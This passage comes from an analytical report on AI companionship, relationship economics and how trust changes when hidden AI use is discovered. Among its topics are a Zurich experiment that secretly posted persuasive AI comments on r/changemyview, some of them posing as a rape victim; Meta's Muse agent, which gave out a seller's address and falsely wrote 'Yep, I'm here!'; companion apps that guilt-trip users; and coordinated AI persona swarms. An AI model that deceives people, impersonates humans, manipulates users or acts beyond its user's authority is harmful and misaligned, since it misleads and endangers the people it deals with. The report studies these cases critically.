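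15 × (4,000 + 80) + 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 14) = 82,200 tokens

If it also generates 500 tokens per reply, most of them reasoning that the user never sees, the daily total for 1,000 people is 82.2 million tokens read and 7.5 million generated. The table calculates costs from the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). For comparison, it also lists the median US wage for customer service staff in May 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*.

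| Who or what does the talking | Price | Cost per day | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, by text | $0.10 per million tokens read, $0.50 generated | $12 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, by text | $2 and $10 | $239 | $87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, by text | $4 and $20 | $479 | $175 |
| GPT-Live-1, by voice | $0.05 per minute | $750, plus the model behind it | $274, plus the model behind it |
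| Human staff | $21.53 per hour | $5,383 | $1,965 |

The text figures are rough. Newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, which could raise the cost by nearly a third. But Anthropic charges much less for text the model has just processed, which would cut the Opus bill to about $200. The voice price covers every minute a session is open, including silences.

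The human figure covers only wages, not the cost of training and supervising the roughly 44 employees the operator would need on five-day weeks. If each employee messaged three people at once, wages would fall to about $1,800 a day, still nearly four times the Opus figure.

Prices are also falling. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as the previous Haiku, released a year earlier (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

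Remembering more of each user's history costs more. These conversations would add about 3,000 tokens per user per day. If the model reread every past conversation in full, the history would pass 100,000 tokens after 33 days, when Haiku's price rises fivefold. After about 11 months, it would exceed the million tokens that the model can read at once. An operator would therefore have to rely on summaries, which might omit the small details that a friend would remember.

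### Users, regular users and people with a relationship

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

Far fewer people have anything like a relationship with an AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) gives figures from a separate survey for US adults who use the internet.

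| What people report | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to look up information | 82% | Aged 15–22, 16 countries |
| Have asked AI for advice | 68% | Aged 15–22, 16 countries |
| Have used AI as a companion | 33% | Aged 15–22, 16 countries |
| Use AI at least once a day | 20% | Aged 15–22, US, UK and Canada |
| Have significant social or emotional interactions with AI | 27% | US adult internet users |
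| Consider their AI a friend | about 9% | US adult internet users |

The last figure is a third of the 27%, or more than 22 million people if about 250 million American adults use the internet. But "friend" can mean many things. Almost half of the young Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was medium. Gallup's researchers also warned that young people may expect different things from an AI companion than from a human friend.

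Companies' own user totals can mislead. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Chinese companion XiaoIce had 660 million users, Character.AI had 28 million active users, and Replika had 2.5 million. XiaoIce's total may include people who tried it only once. Developers released 3,200 new companion apps in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to the research firm Appfigures, cited by the Atlanta newspaper AJC.

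### Spokes and communities

An AI with 1,000 users who never meet has 1,000 ties, one to each user. A village of 1,000 people could have 499,500 ties (1,000 × 999/2) if everyone knew everyone else. Even if each villager knew only 20 others, the village would have 10,000 ties.

An AI's separate relationships add up when a result depends on how many people do the same small thing. If an AI had a million users and one in a hundred signed a petition at its suggestion, the petition would gain 10,000 signatures, and the signers would not need to know each other. The same goes for votes, small donations and product reviews.

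Thousands of relationships add up less well when one person has to take a large risk. The Amsterdam bank in Coleman's story paid out £200,000 because it knew Hambros. A thousand strangers who liked the shipowner would not have helped, because the bank had no reason to believe them. People in a village can trust a newcomer more safely because they can ask a neighbour about him and warn each other if he cheats, but users who have never met can't do either.

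### Why an AI can't easily act as a broker

The sociologist Ronald Burt argued in *Structural Holes* (1992) that a person gains from knowing people who don't know each other. Such a broker hears news from each side early and can choose whom to introduce and when. An AI used by everyone in a town seems well placed for this role. For example, one user might tell it that she wants to sell her van while another is looking for one.

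But the copy talking to the buyer normally has no access to the seller's conversation. Product designers usually keep each user's stored memory separate, because few people would confide in an assistant that might tell a neighbour what they said. Privacy law is also a barrier, since a company in the European Union generally may not collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. So although copies of one model may hear from both sides of thousands of possible deals, no single copy knows enough to arrange one.

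The company operating an AI system can have access to more information than any single copy of the AI. INGENIO, a Spanish research institute, describes interviews with 17 people in romantic relationships with AI. They tended to share more sensitive information, including health problems and political views, as their trust grew. The researchers warn that the platforms can store this information and may share it with third parties. Any broker's power gained from these conversations is likely to go to the company, and users may not know they have given it that power.

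An AI could broker deals openly by asking both users whether they want an introduction. The two users would then know each other, and the AI would gain some credit if the deal went well. A workplace may be the easiest setting for this, since an employer can give one assistant access to everyone's calendars and project files, but employees might be more careful about what they told it.

### When every relationship fails together

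Suppose an operator has 1,000 relationships, each with a 5% chance of breaking down in a given year. If they fail independently, the operator loses about 50 a year and almost never more than 75. Now suppose they all depend on one AI model, and each year there is a 5% chance of a change that ruins them all. The average loss is still 50 a year, but the operator loses none in most years and all 1,000 about once in 20 years.

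The 2023 Replika update described earlier was one such case. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. In response, it tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users, which changed relationships outside Italy as well.

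De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because people were posting much more. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point around the same date in 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

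Forum members were probably more attached than most users, so the posts can't show how many relationships suffered. But they suggest that some people were attached to a particular personality, and that an operator can't assume they would accept a replacement. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn losing their companion at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

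Later changes also reached many people at once. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite a petition to keep it, and a sudden change to the voice of Amazon's Alexa early that year upset many users, AJC reports. Some people in INGENIO's study lost their AI partners when a model was updated or a platform deleted the character. A few of them saved their entire chat histories and felt that the files preserved their partner's existence.

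Companies now announce some of these endings in advance. Anthropic has committed to keeping Haiku 5.5 available until October 2027, a year after its release, but no longer. A user who talked to it for 15 minutes a day would have spent less than half of the 200 hours that Hall associates with close friendship by then.

A scandal can spread in the same way. If one copy of a model reveals a user's secret, everyone else who uses that model has reason to worry that the same thing could happen to them. By contrast, if one bank clerk steals from a customer, other customers may still trust their own clerk.

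### When users compare notes

Inconsistent promises are also harder to get away with when an AI has many relationships. Suppose an AI tells each of 1,000 users that they are first on the waiting list for the same apartment. Two users posting this online would be enough to expose the contradiction. If each user has a 1% chance of posting, the probability that at least two do is over 99.9%. With a 0.3% chance, it is about 80%. If the AI had told only two people, each with a 1% chance of posting, the probability would be 1 in 10,000.

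Users gather in places where they could compare what an AI has told each of them. In the first two months of 2023, 3,784 people posted in the Replika forums. Users can also share screenshots, whereas people comparing a politician's private promises usually have only their memories.

An AI can contradict itself across users even if its operator didn't intend to deceive anyone. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the notes about each user may make those answers differ more. But users have little reason to rely on a promise that depends on chance. To find contradictions before users do, an assessor can have 20 people ask the AI for the same commitment and compare the replies. The test should include compliments, since an AI that calls every user its favourite person to talk to is also making incompatible claims.

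### Coordinated AI personas

Someone with no community to vouch for them might try to fake one. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal. The accounts vary their tone and content, so they can look like unconnected people who happen to agree.

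Agreement is persuasive only if people reached it independently. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person who judges it is right 60% of the time. If ten people independently call it true, the odds that it is true are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If the ten are instead accounts controlled by one operator, who is also right 60% of the time, the probability is only 60%. If the operator would have made them call the claim true whether or not it was, their agreement is no evidence.

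It is still unclear how much influence such groups could gain. Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. They also cite evidence that a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, run by human workers, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. AI removes some of the limits on what those workers could do, but an account that posts more does not necessarily earn more trust.

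Investigators can look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. This becomes harder when the accounts vary their behaviour, and investigators may mistake a real grassroots campaign for a fake one. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring with public audits, mainly to make coordination harder and more likely to be discovered. They also expect people who learn that much online speech comes from AI to trust platforms and other users less. People could then be less willing to give a first hearing to an honest AI that says what it is.

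When an AI has many endorsements, an assessor should find out how many different people gave them. If nobody can trace a group of accounts to different people, the group should count as one endorsement.

### Counting the ties that matter

A model change is a natural test of whether a relationship belongs to the AI. Before the change, the assessor can record what a sample of users entrust to the AI and how they respond when it asks for a favour, then check again one and three months later. If the operator introduces the new model gradually, users who still have the old one provide a comparison group. The assessor should exclude users who return only because their files are there.

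Users who keep returning aren't always loyal. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, when users said they were about to leave. Relationships that last because of these tactics shouldn't count as relationship capital, and they may end abruptly once users recognise the manipulation.

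The assessor should also count new relationships that come through existing ones. A user who recommends an AI to her sister risks some of her own credibility. Her recommendation is weaker evidence of trust if it earns her a discount. It is a good sign if the people she refers entrust more to the AI at the start than people who found it through an advertisement.

These two counts show whether the AI's relationships can sustain themselves. Let s be the share of ties that survive a year and r the number of new ties that each existing one brings in. Without advertising, N ties become

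N × (s + r)

after a year, so they grow only if s + r is greater than 1. If 70% of ties survive and every ten bring in one new one, a million ties shrink to 800,000 after a year and about 328,000 after five. Heavy advertising could hide that decline, so the assessor should count users who came through advertisements separately.

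## Public reactions when undisclosed AI was found out

People who don't know they are dealing with an AI can feel goodwill toward it as if it were a person, but they may lose that goodwill when they find out. In laboratory experiments, researchers usually tell participants at the end. Elsewhere, people have found out from a therapist's shared screen or a company founder's post on Twitter, and many have said publicly what they objected to.

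### Google Duplex and Koko

In May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, its software for making bookings by phone, at a developer conference. In one, Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a human caller while booking a haircut, and the salon employee gave no sign of realising she was talking to software. Critics accused Google of designing it to deceive, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. The salon had apparently lost nothing, so much of the anger must have been about where such calls might lead.

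Koko is an online service where people give each other emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages that helpers wrote with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Recipients had rated these messages more highly than ones written by humans alone. But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and that Koko had dropped the feature. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without asking them. Morris replied that he had worded the post badly and that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. He gave no figures for how recipients' feelings changed, so this well-known case is limited evidence of how people react when they discover AI involvement.

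### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 in the archive that the moderators later released.

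The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* For some posts, language models saw only the post. For others, they also received a profile of the person who wrote it, including age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply appeared on the forum after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

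AI replies written with a profile of the poster earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, 18% of the time. Those written without a profile earned one 17% of the time, and those in the forum's own style 9%. Direct replies from humans earned one about 3% of the time. Profiling people became one of the main complaints, but there is no sign that it made the replies more persuasive, since the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but excluded posts that later disappeared, leaving 478. The AI's rates could be too high if people tended to delete their posts when they disliked the replies.

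Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify the released comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person. That figure includes ordinary claims about a job, so it doesn't show how many comments invented a trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience that the accounts didn't have.

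The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the researchers' draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since people may keep such doubts to themselves. Reddit's filters stopped most of the accounts. Ho reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of the 34 were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, so other people could no longer see their posts. The other 13 together kept posting about 10 to 15 comments a day.

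The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended. According to a magazine report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the two sides then corresponded for more than a month. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, and they filed an ethics complaint with the university. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because of its hostility, and had thought of the forum as "a safe human place".

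Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands without specifying them. Reddit banned the accounts, which made their karma worthless. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published part of the instructions given to the model for profiling users. The instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and told the model it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

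### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that they could not have learned the same thing without deception, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and paid volunteers in a laboratory are a poor guide to what a malicious actor could do on a real forum. They pointed out that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the forum gets about 7,000 posts a day, so their comments made little difference. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

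Realism is a reasonable argument for hiding the AI, since warning the forum's users would have changed the experiment, but it is a much weaker argument for impersonating a rape victim. The researchers could have measured how persuasive AI is with replies that made no personal claims. Their point about volume doesn't answer MacGregor's complaint either, because a few secret bots are enough to make someone wonder whether everybody else is a bot too.

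The university's own position was less clear. It had formally warned the lead researcher, but it first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It then said that its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended following the platform's rules, but that such advice was not binding. It later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. By then the researchers had apologised and decided not to publish.

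### Therapists who secretly used ChatGPT

In 2025 the journalist Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review on therapists who used chatbots without telling their clients. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* retells the cases. Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, was in an online session when the connection became poor and he suggested turning off the cameras. His therapist accidentally shared his own screen, and Declan watched him put Declan's words into ChatGPT and choose from its answers. Declan kept quiet and started repeating ChatGPT's ideas back to the therapist, who agreed with them enthusiastically. When Declan confronted him at their next session, the therapist cried and said he had run out of ideas, but still charged for the session.

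Another client, Hope, messaged her therapist after her dog died. The reply was tender, but it began with a leftover request for a "more human, heartfelt" response. The therapist said she had used AI because she had never had a dog. Hope, who had gone into therapy for help with trusting people, said she felt betrayed and trusted the therapist less.

Clarke had a milder experience of her own. She was pleased to receive an unusually long email from her therapist because she thought the therapist must have spent time on it. When Clarke asked about its odd font and punctuation, the therapist said she dictated her longer emails to AI. Clarke still wondered whether her own private message had gone into ChatGPT.

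These accounts show that AI can damage trust even when a qualified person sends every message under their real name. They can't show how people usually react, because Clarke found Declan by asking on Reddit, where clients with a grievance are more likely to answer than clients who didn't mind.

### Muse and the keyboard buyer

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted a buyer's offer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't home and didn't know about the deal.

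The buyer had good reason to think Robb was writing the messages. If the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly has the details right, the buyer had brought his wife and daughter, waited outside for over 20 minutes, and left Robb a negative rating. At that point he was angry because Robb had apparently lied about being home, not because of AI.

Once Robb told the story online, attention moved to the risk to him. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*, reports that users were worried about AI systems making decisions independently. About two days after the story spread, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have acted on permission Robb had already given. Robb and the buyer made peace, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Sataua reported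 in October that downloads of Muse had soared since its launch, so Meta doesn't seem to have lost many users over the episode.

### What people were angry about

The Zurich experiment involved a hidden AI, invented life stories, a lack of consent, and talk of rape and abuse, so its critics could have been angry about any of these. Two other cases help separate these factors because they lack some of them. In 2014, according to Swissinfo, academics, lawyers and politicians criticized Facebook for secretly altering thousands of users' newsfeeds to see how it affected their moods. That experiment involved no impersonation. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI that argued with people in the comments on YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", using an account whose profile said it was an AI.

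| Case | Hidden AI | False identity | Missing consent | Intimate setting | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook newsfeeds | No | No | Yes | No | Facebook |
| Google Duplex | Yes | Human-sounding voice only | Yes | No | Google |
| Koko | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | Koko |
| r/changemyview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Researchers and university |
| Therapists | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Therapists |
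| Muse | Yes | Posed as the seller | Yes | No | Seller, then Muse |
| YouTube commenter | No | No | Apparently | No | Hardly anyone |

Some people object to the AI itself. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), called the Zurich replies "slop", meaning unwanted machine-written text. To MacGregor, the forum's whole value was that it was human. But its moderators objected more selectively. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members, and they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

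The false identities seem to have made the reaction much worse, and a human researcher who made up the same stories would probably have caused a scandal too. Learning that a machine wrote an argument about teachers' pay doesn't change how good the argument is, but a rape survivor's account is evidence only if it happened. This may be why readers of Retraction Watch disagreed so sharply in its comments. One asked why it mattered who had written the words if they had an effect, while another wanted to know whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflected actual single Black parents or just stereotypes.

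The formal complaints centred on missing consent, and Facebook's experience shows that this can provoke anger even without AI. Yet the YouTube account apparently had no consent from the people it argued with, and the paper reports nothing worse than disagreement, along with some likes and supportive replies. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment was small, its own researchers described the reaction, and YouTube removed many of the first comments, possibly because the account admitted to being a bot. The researchers thought it very likely that this admission had put some users off, but it also seems to have prevented an outcry against them.

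ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes research by Danielle Hass, who asked people to imagine using AI to write personal messages. They felt guilty, mainly because it seemed dishonest, and those who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't. Scott Claessens found that people judge AI users as lazier and less trustworthy even when they are open about it. Few people mind a birthday card with a printed verse, however. Claessens's explanation is that people want effort from those close to them because it shows that they care. Clarke's reaction to the long email fits this explanation, since she had taken its length as a sign of effort, but AI had made it easy to write.

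The angriest people had been counting on the very thing the AI replaced. Forum members were counting on other people's real experiences, therapy clients on a therapist's attention, and the keyboard buyer on someone actually being there. A salon that takes a booking from Duplex mostly needs the customer to turn up, and the salon's employee was not among those who complained. This explanation fits the cases, but there are few of them, and testing it properly would take an experiment.

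### Who took the blame

People mostly blamed whoever had decided to hide the AI. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 all helped to write the Zurich replies, but critics blamed the researchers and the university. Declan and Hope were upset with their therapists, not with ChatGPT. People blamed Google for Duplex because it had designed the deception. Muse is the exception, since Robb had not intended to deceive anyone and the agent made up his whereabouts on its own. As agents do more without supervision, there may be more cases in which neither the user nor the maker chose to deceive anyone.

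Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Reddit responded by increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Honest users now face more checks and suspicion, and forum members would probably be less receptive to an openly labelled AI than before.

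### Discoveries that caused no scandal

All these cases became known because somebody confessed, boasted or slipped up. The articles therefore leave out therapists whose AI use goes unnoticed, and most clients who find out and don't care.

Anger can look far more common than it is when journalists are more likely to hear about angry people than about others. Suppose 1,000 people discover that they have been dealing with a hidden AI, and 100 of them are angry. If journalists hear about 20% of the angry people but only 1% of the other 900, they will have 20 angry cases and nine others. Anger would then appear in 69% of those cases, although only 10% of the people were angry.

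Discoveries of undisclosed AI that drew little public reaction are hard to find, but there are traces of some. When the AI agent Kai Gritun's undisclosed work on open-source projects came to light, the best-known warning came from a security company. Maintainers can test code no matter who wrote it, so they were not relying on the author being human the way Hope relied on her therapist being human.

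To learn how people normally react, an assessor should start from everyone who dealt with the hidden AI, including those who never complained. A company that has used one in customer service could tell a random sample of those customers and ask how they feel about it. It could do the same with customers whose messages were written by a junior employee under a manager's name. If both groups are equally annoyed, they mind that someone else wrote the messages, and the use of AI adds little to their annoyance.

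## How much trust is lost on discovery, and whether early disclosure prevents it

Unlike people who read a label, people who discover that they have been dealing with an AI also learn that somebody has been deceiving them. The public cases suggest that the deception often hurts more than the use of AI, but the reactions of a few angry people aren't enough to estimate how much trust people usually lose. Experiments can measure this, although most have tested reactions to a single message or conversation.

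### What discovery adds to a label

Bayes' rule shows why hiding an AI can cost more than admitting to one. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that the partner she is texting is honest. Suppose also that 5% of honest AI partners would hide what they are, compared with 80% of dishonest ones. If she discovers that her partner is an AI and hid it, the probability that it is honest falls to

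(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36

If the AI had told her at the start, the probability would have risen to about 0.98. She might still have preferred a human, but she would have had more reason to believe what the AI told her.

Discovery also casts doubt on whatever she had accepted on her partner's word, such as its sympathy and its life story. She can still rely on a recipe that worked when she tried it. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants readily accepted excuses when the undisclosed AI forgot their names or introduced itself twice. Once they heard that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, probably because they reinterpreted those slips in hindsight. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one wrote. The researchers measured trust only before the reveal, so we don't know how much of it survived.

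### How much of the damage comes from the lie

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tried to separate people's dislike of AI from their dislike of being lied to. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance, falling ill and getting less cover than they had expected. The insurer had said either that it used AI or that it didn't, and participants then learned whether AI had in fact calculated their cover. All ratings are out of 7.

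| What the insurer said | What it did | Attitude to insurer | Likely to renew | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | No AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| No AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Attitudes were 1.27 points lower towards the insurer that secretly used AI than towards the one that honestly did without it. About 70% of that gap also appeared when the insurer admitted using AI, which leaves 0.37 points for the lie. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test this 0.37-point difference. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the lie increased the sense of betrayal, had a borderline effect on attitudes, and made no detectable difference to renewals.

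In this scenario, the AI caused most of the loss of trust, and early disclosure would have prevented only a small part. But participants may have blamed the AI for their poor insurance cover. They also had little trust to lose, since they rated the insurance industry at only 3.0 before the experiment. Someone who discovers that a friend is an AI loses more trust than these participants did.

### People who admit to using AI

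The best-known research on disclosure concerns people who use AI in their work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in all of them people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples from this research, which had over 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

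Softer wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. Whether the disclosure was voluntary also made no difference. According to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among those who used AI often.

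Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. People who admit to using AI therefore lose less trust than people who get caught, but more than people who say nothing and are never caught.

These percentages probably don't carry over to an AI that speaks for itself. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss to impressions that the person is working in an unusual way, is less committed to the job and is less authentic. The impression about commitment hardly applies to an AI, because nobody expected it to write the message without AI. Glessmer (2025) quotes a passage from the original paper saying that people trust a human who discloses AI use even less than an AI doing the same task alone. The finding that exposure reduces trust more than admission does should carry over better, because an AI's operator can hide something just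 as a professor can.

Some AI labels reduce trust very little. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people read informational texts that were either labelled as AI-written or unlabelled. They rated the trustworthiness of labelled texts at 5.21 and unlabelled ones at 5.38, a difference that could be due to chance. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a one-line notice did not reduce trust among 40 news readers, but a detailed account of how the journalists had used AI did. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites further studies in which disclosure reduced trust in news, and one on advertising that found both positive and negative effects.

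### Telling people before or after a health message

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, compared early disclosure with later exposure. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on topics such as melanoma and antibiotics. Some posts carried a notice that AI had generated or edited them, some carried a notice that no AI was involved, and others had no notice. Another group saw the posts without a notice, then read that news reports had found the CDC was using AI for such posts and had chosen not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, AI was not used in any of the posts, so differences in quality can't explain the results.

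Early disclosure lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and trust in the CDC by only 0.01 points. Later exposure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.51 points. The participants who learned late had already rated the posts, so the experiment didn't test whether exposure would have damaged the posts' credibility too.

People also learned slightly less from posts with an AI notice. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less, but in their statistical model the 17% is a reduction in the odds of answering a question correctly. The average participant got 6.3 of the eight questions right, so the reduction amounts to about a quarter of a question.

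Falsely denying AI use would have added little to the CDC's credibility. Participants did not find posts with a denial significantly more credible than posts with no notice, and those shown no notice generally didn't suspect AI.

Early disclosure therefore protected the institution but slightly weakened the message. This result can be reconciled with the losses that Schilke and Reimann found, because students expect their professor to read their work, whereas few people care who designs a poster about hearing loss. The CDC also had an established reputation, which an unknown AI agent lacks, so an early label could reduce trust in the agent more.

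### Revealing the AI after a longer exchange

Few studies have given people time to form a relationship with an AI before revealing that it was one. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025), 110 people in Hong Kong spent 50 minutes discussing a personal problem with a GPT-4 chatbot. Its replies arrived at human reading and typing speed, and half of the participants thought they were writing to a human counsellor. That half rated the quality of support 7.12 out of 10 before learning it came from an AI and 6.61 afterwards. The other half, who knew from the start, rated it 6.34.

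When participants learned that the chatbot wasn't human, it lost about two-thirds of the advantage it had gained by passing as one, but it was rated no worse than if it had been honest. This is evidence against a large extra penalty for deception. However, participants were rating support they had already received, not deciding whether to confide in the chatbot again, and they could blame the researchers for the deception.

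First impressions may partly persist after people learn the truth. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from an AI with a hidden incentive, some of them through an interface that exposed its manipulative tactics. After everyone was told about the incentive at the end, those who had not used the interface still rated the advice higher than those who had, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) had people rate replies to mental health problems without knowing who wrote them, then again six months later when they did know. People rated the human replies as more authentic the second time, but the other ratings did not clearly change.

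The longest exchange was a nine-week online treatment for social anxiety. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared written feedback from a therapist with feedback drafted by a language model and approved by a psychologist. The researchers misled some of the 263 participants about which kind they were getting. Before treatment, participants found it more credible when they imagined human feedback. But what they were told about the source made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to how well they felt they worked with whoever wrote the feedback. When the researchers offered to reveal the source at the end, only about 20% of participants wanted to know.

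The trial had about 44 people in each feedback group, so it could have missed a modest effect. Participants had also agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which probably made any discovery less of a shock. Still, an operator has little to gain from concealment if it brings no lasting benefit over nine weeks.

To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to let people deal with an AI for several weeks, with money at stake, without telling them it is an AI. They could then randomly assign people to hear the truth from the AI or from an outsider, and compare both groups with people who knew from the start. Everyone would play a trust game with the AI the next day and again a month later. To estimate how much of the loss follows any lie, researchers could add a group whose human partner had used a false name.

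### Whether trust can recover

Most research on repairing trust concerns robots and chatbots that made mistakes, not AI systems that posed as people. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites evidence that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses to a robot's failure. People also trusted a robot more if it tried to fix the problem, even if the fix was imperfect. Users in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained what had gone wrong, though some found them too long.

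Trust is harder to repair after concealment than after an error, because concealment suggests a lack of integrity rather than a lack of ability. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which apologies helped when people attributed an error to incompetence, and another experiment in which explanations that blamed outside circumstances worked best and those that admitted a lack of integrity worked worst. A company that deliberately hid its use of AI can't honestly blame outside circumstances.

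*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that apologies, explanations and promises stop restoring trust as violations accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a failure followed by a simpler response. Denying responsibility can be worse than doing nothing. A company that promises never to hide its AI again should therefore be sure it can keep that promise.

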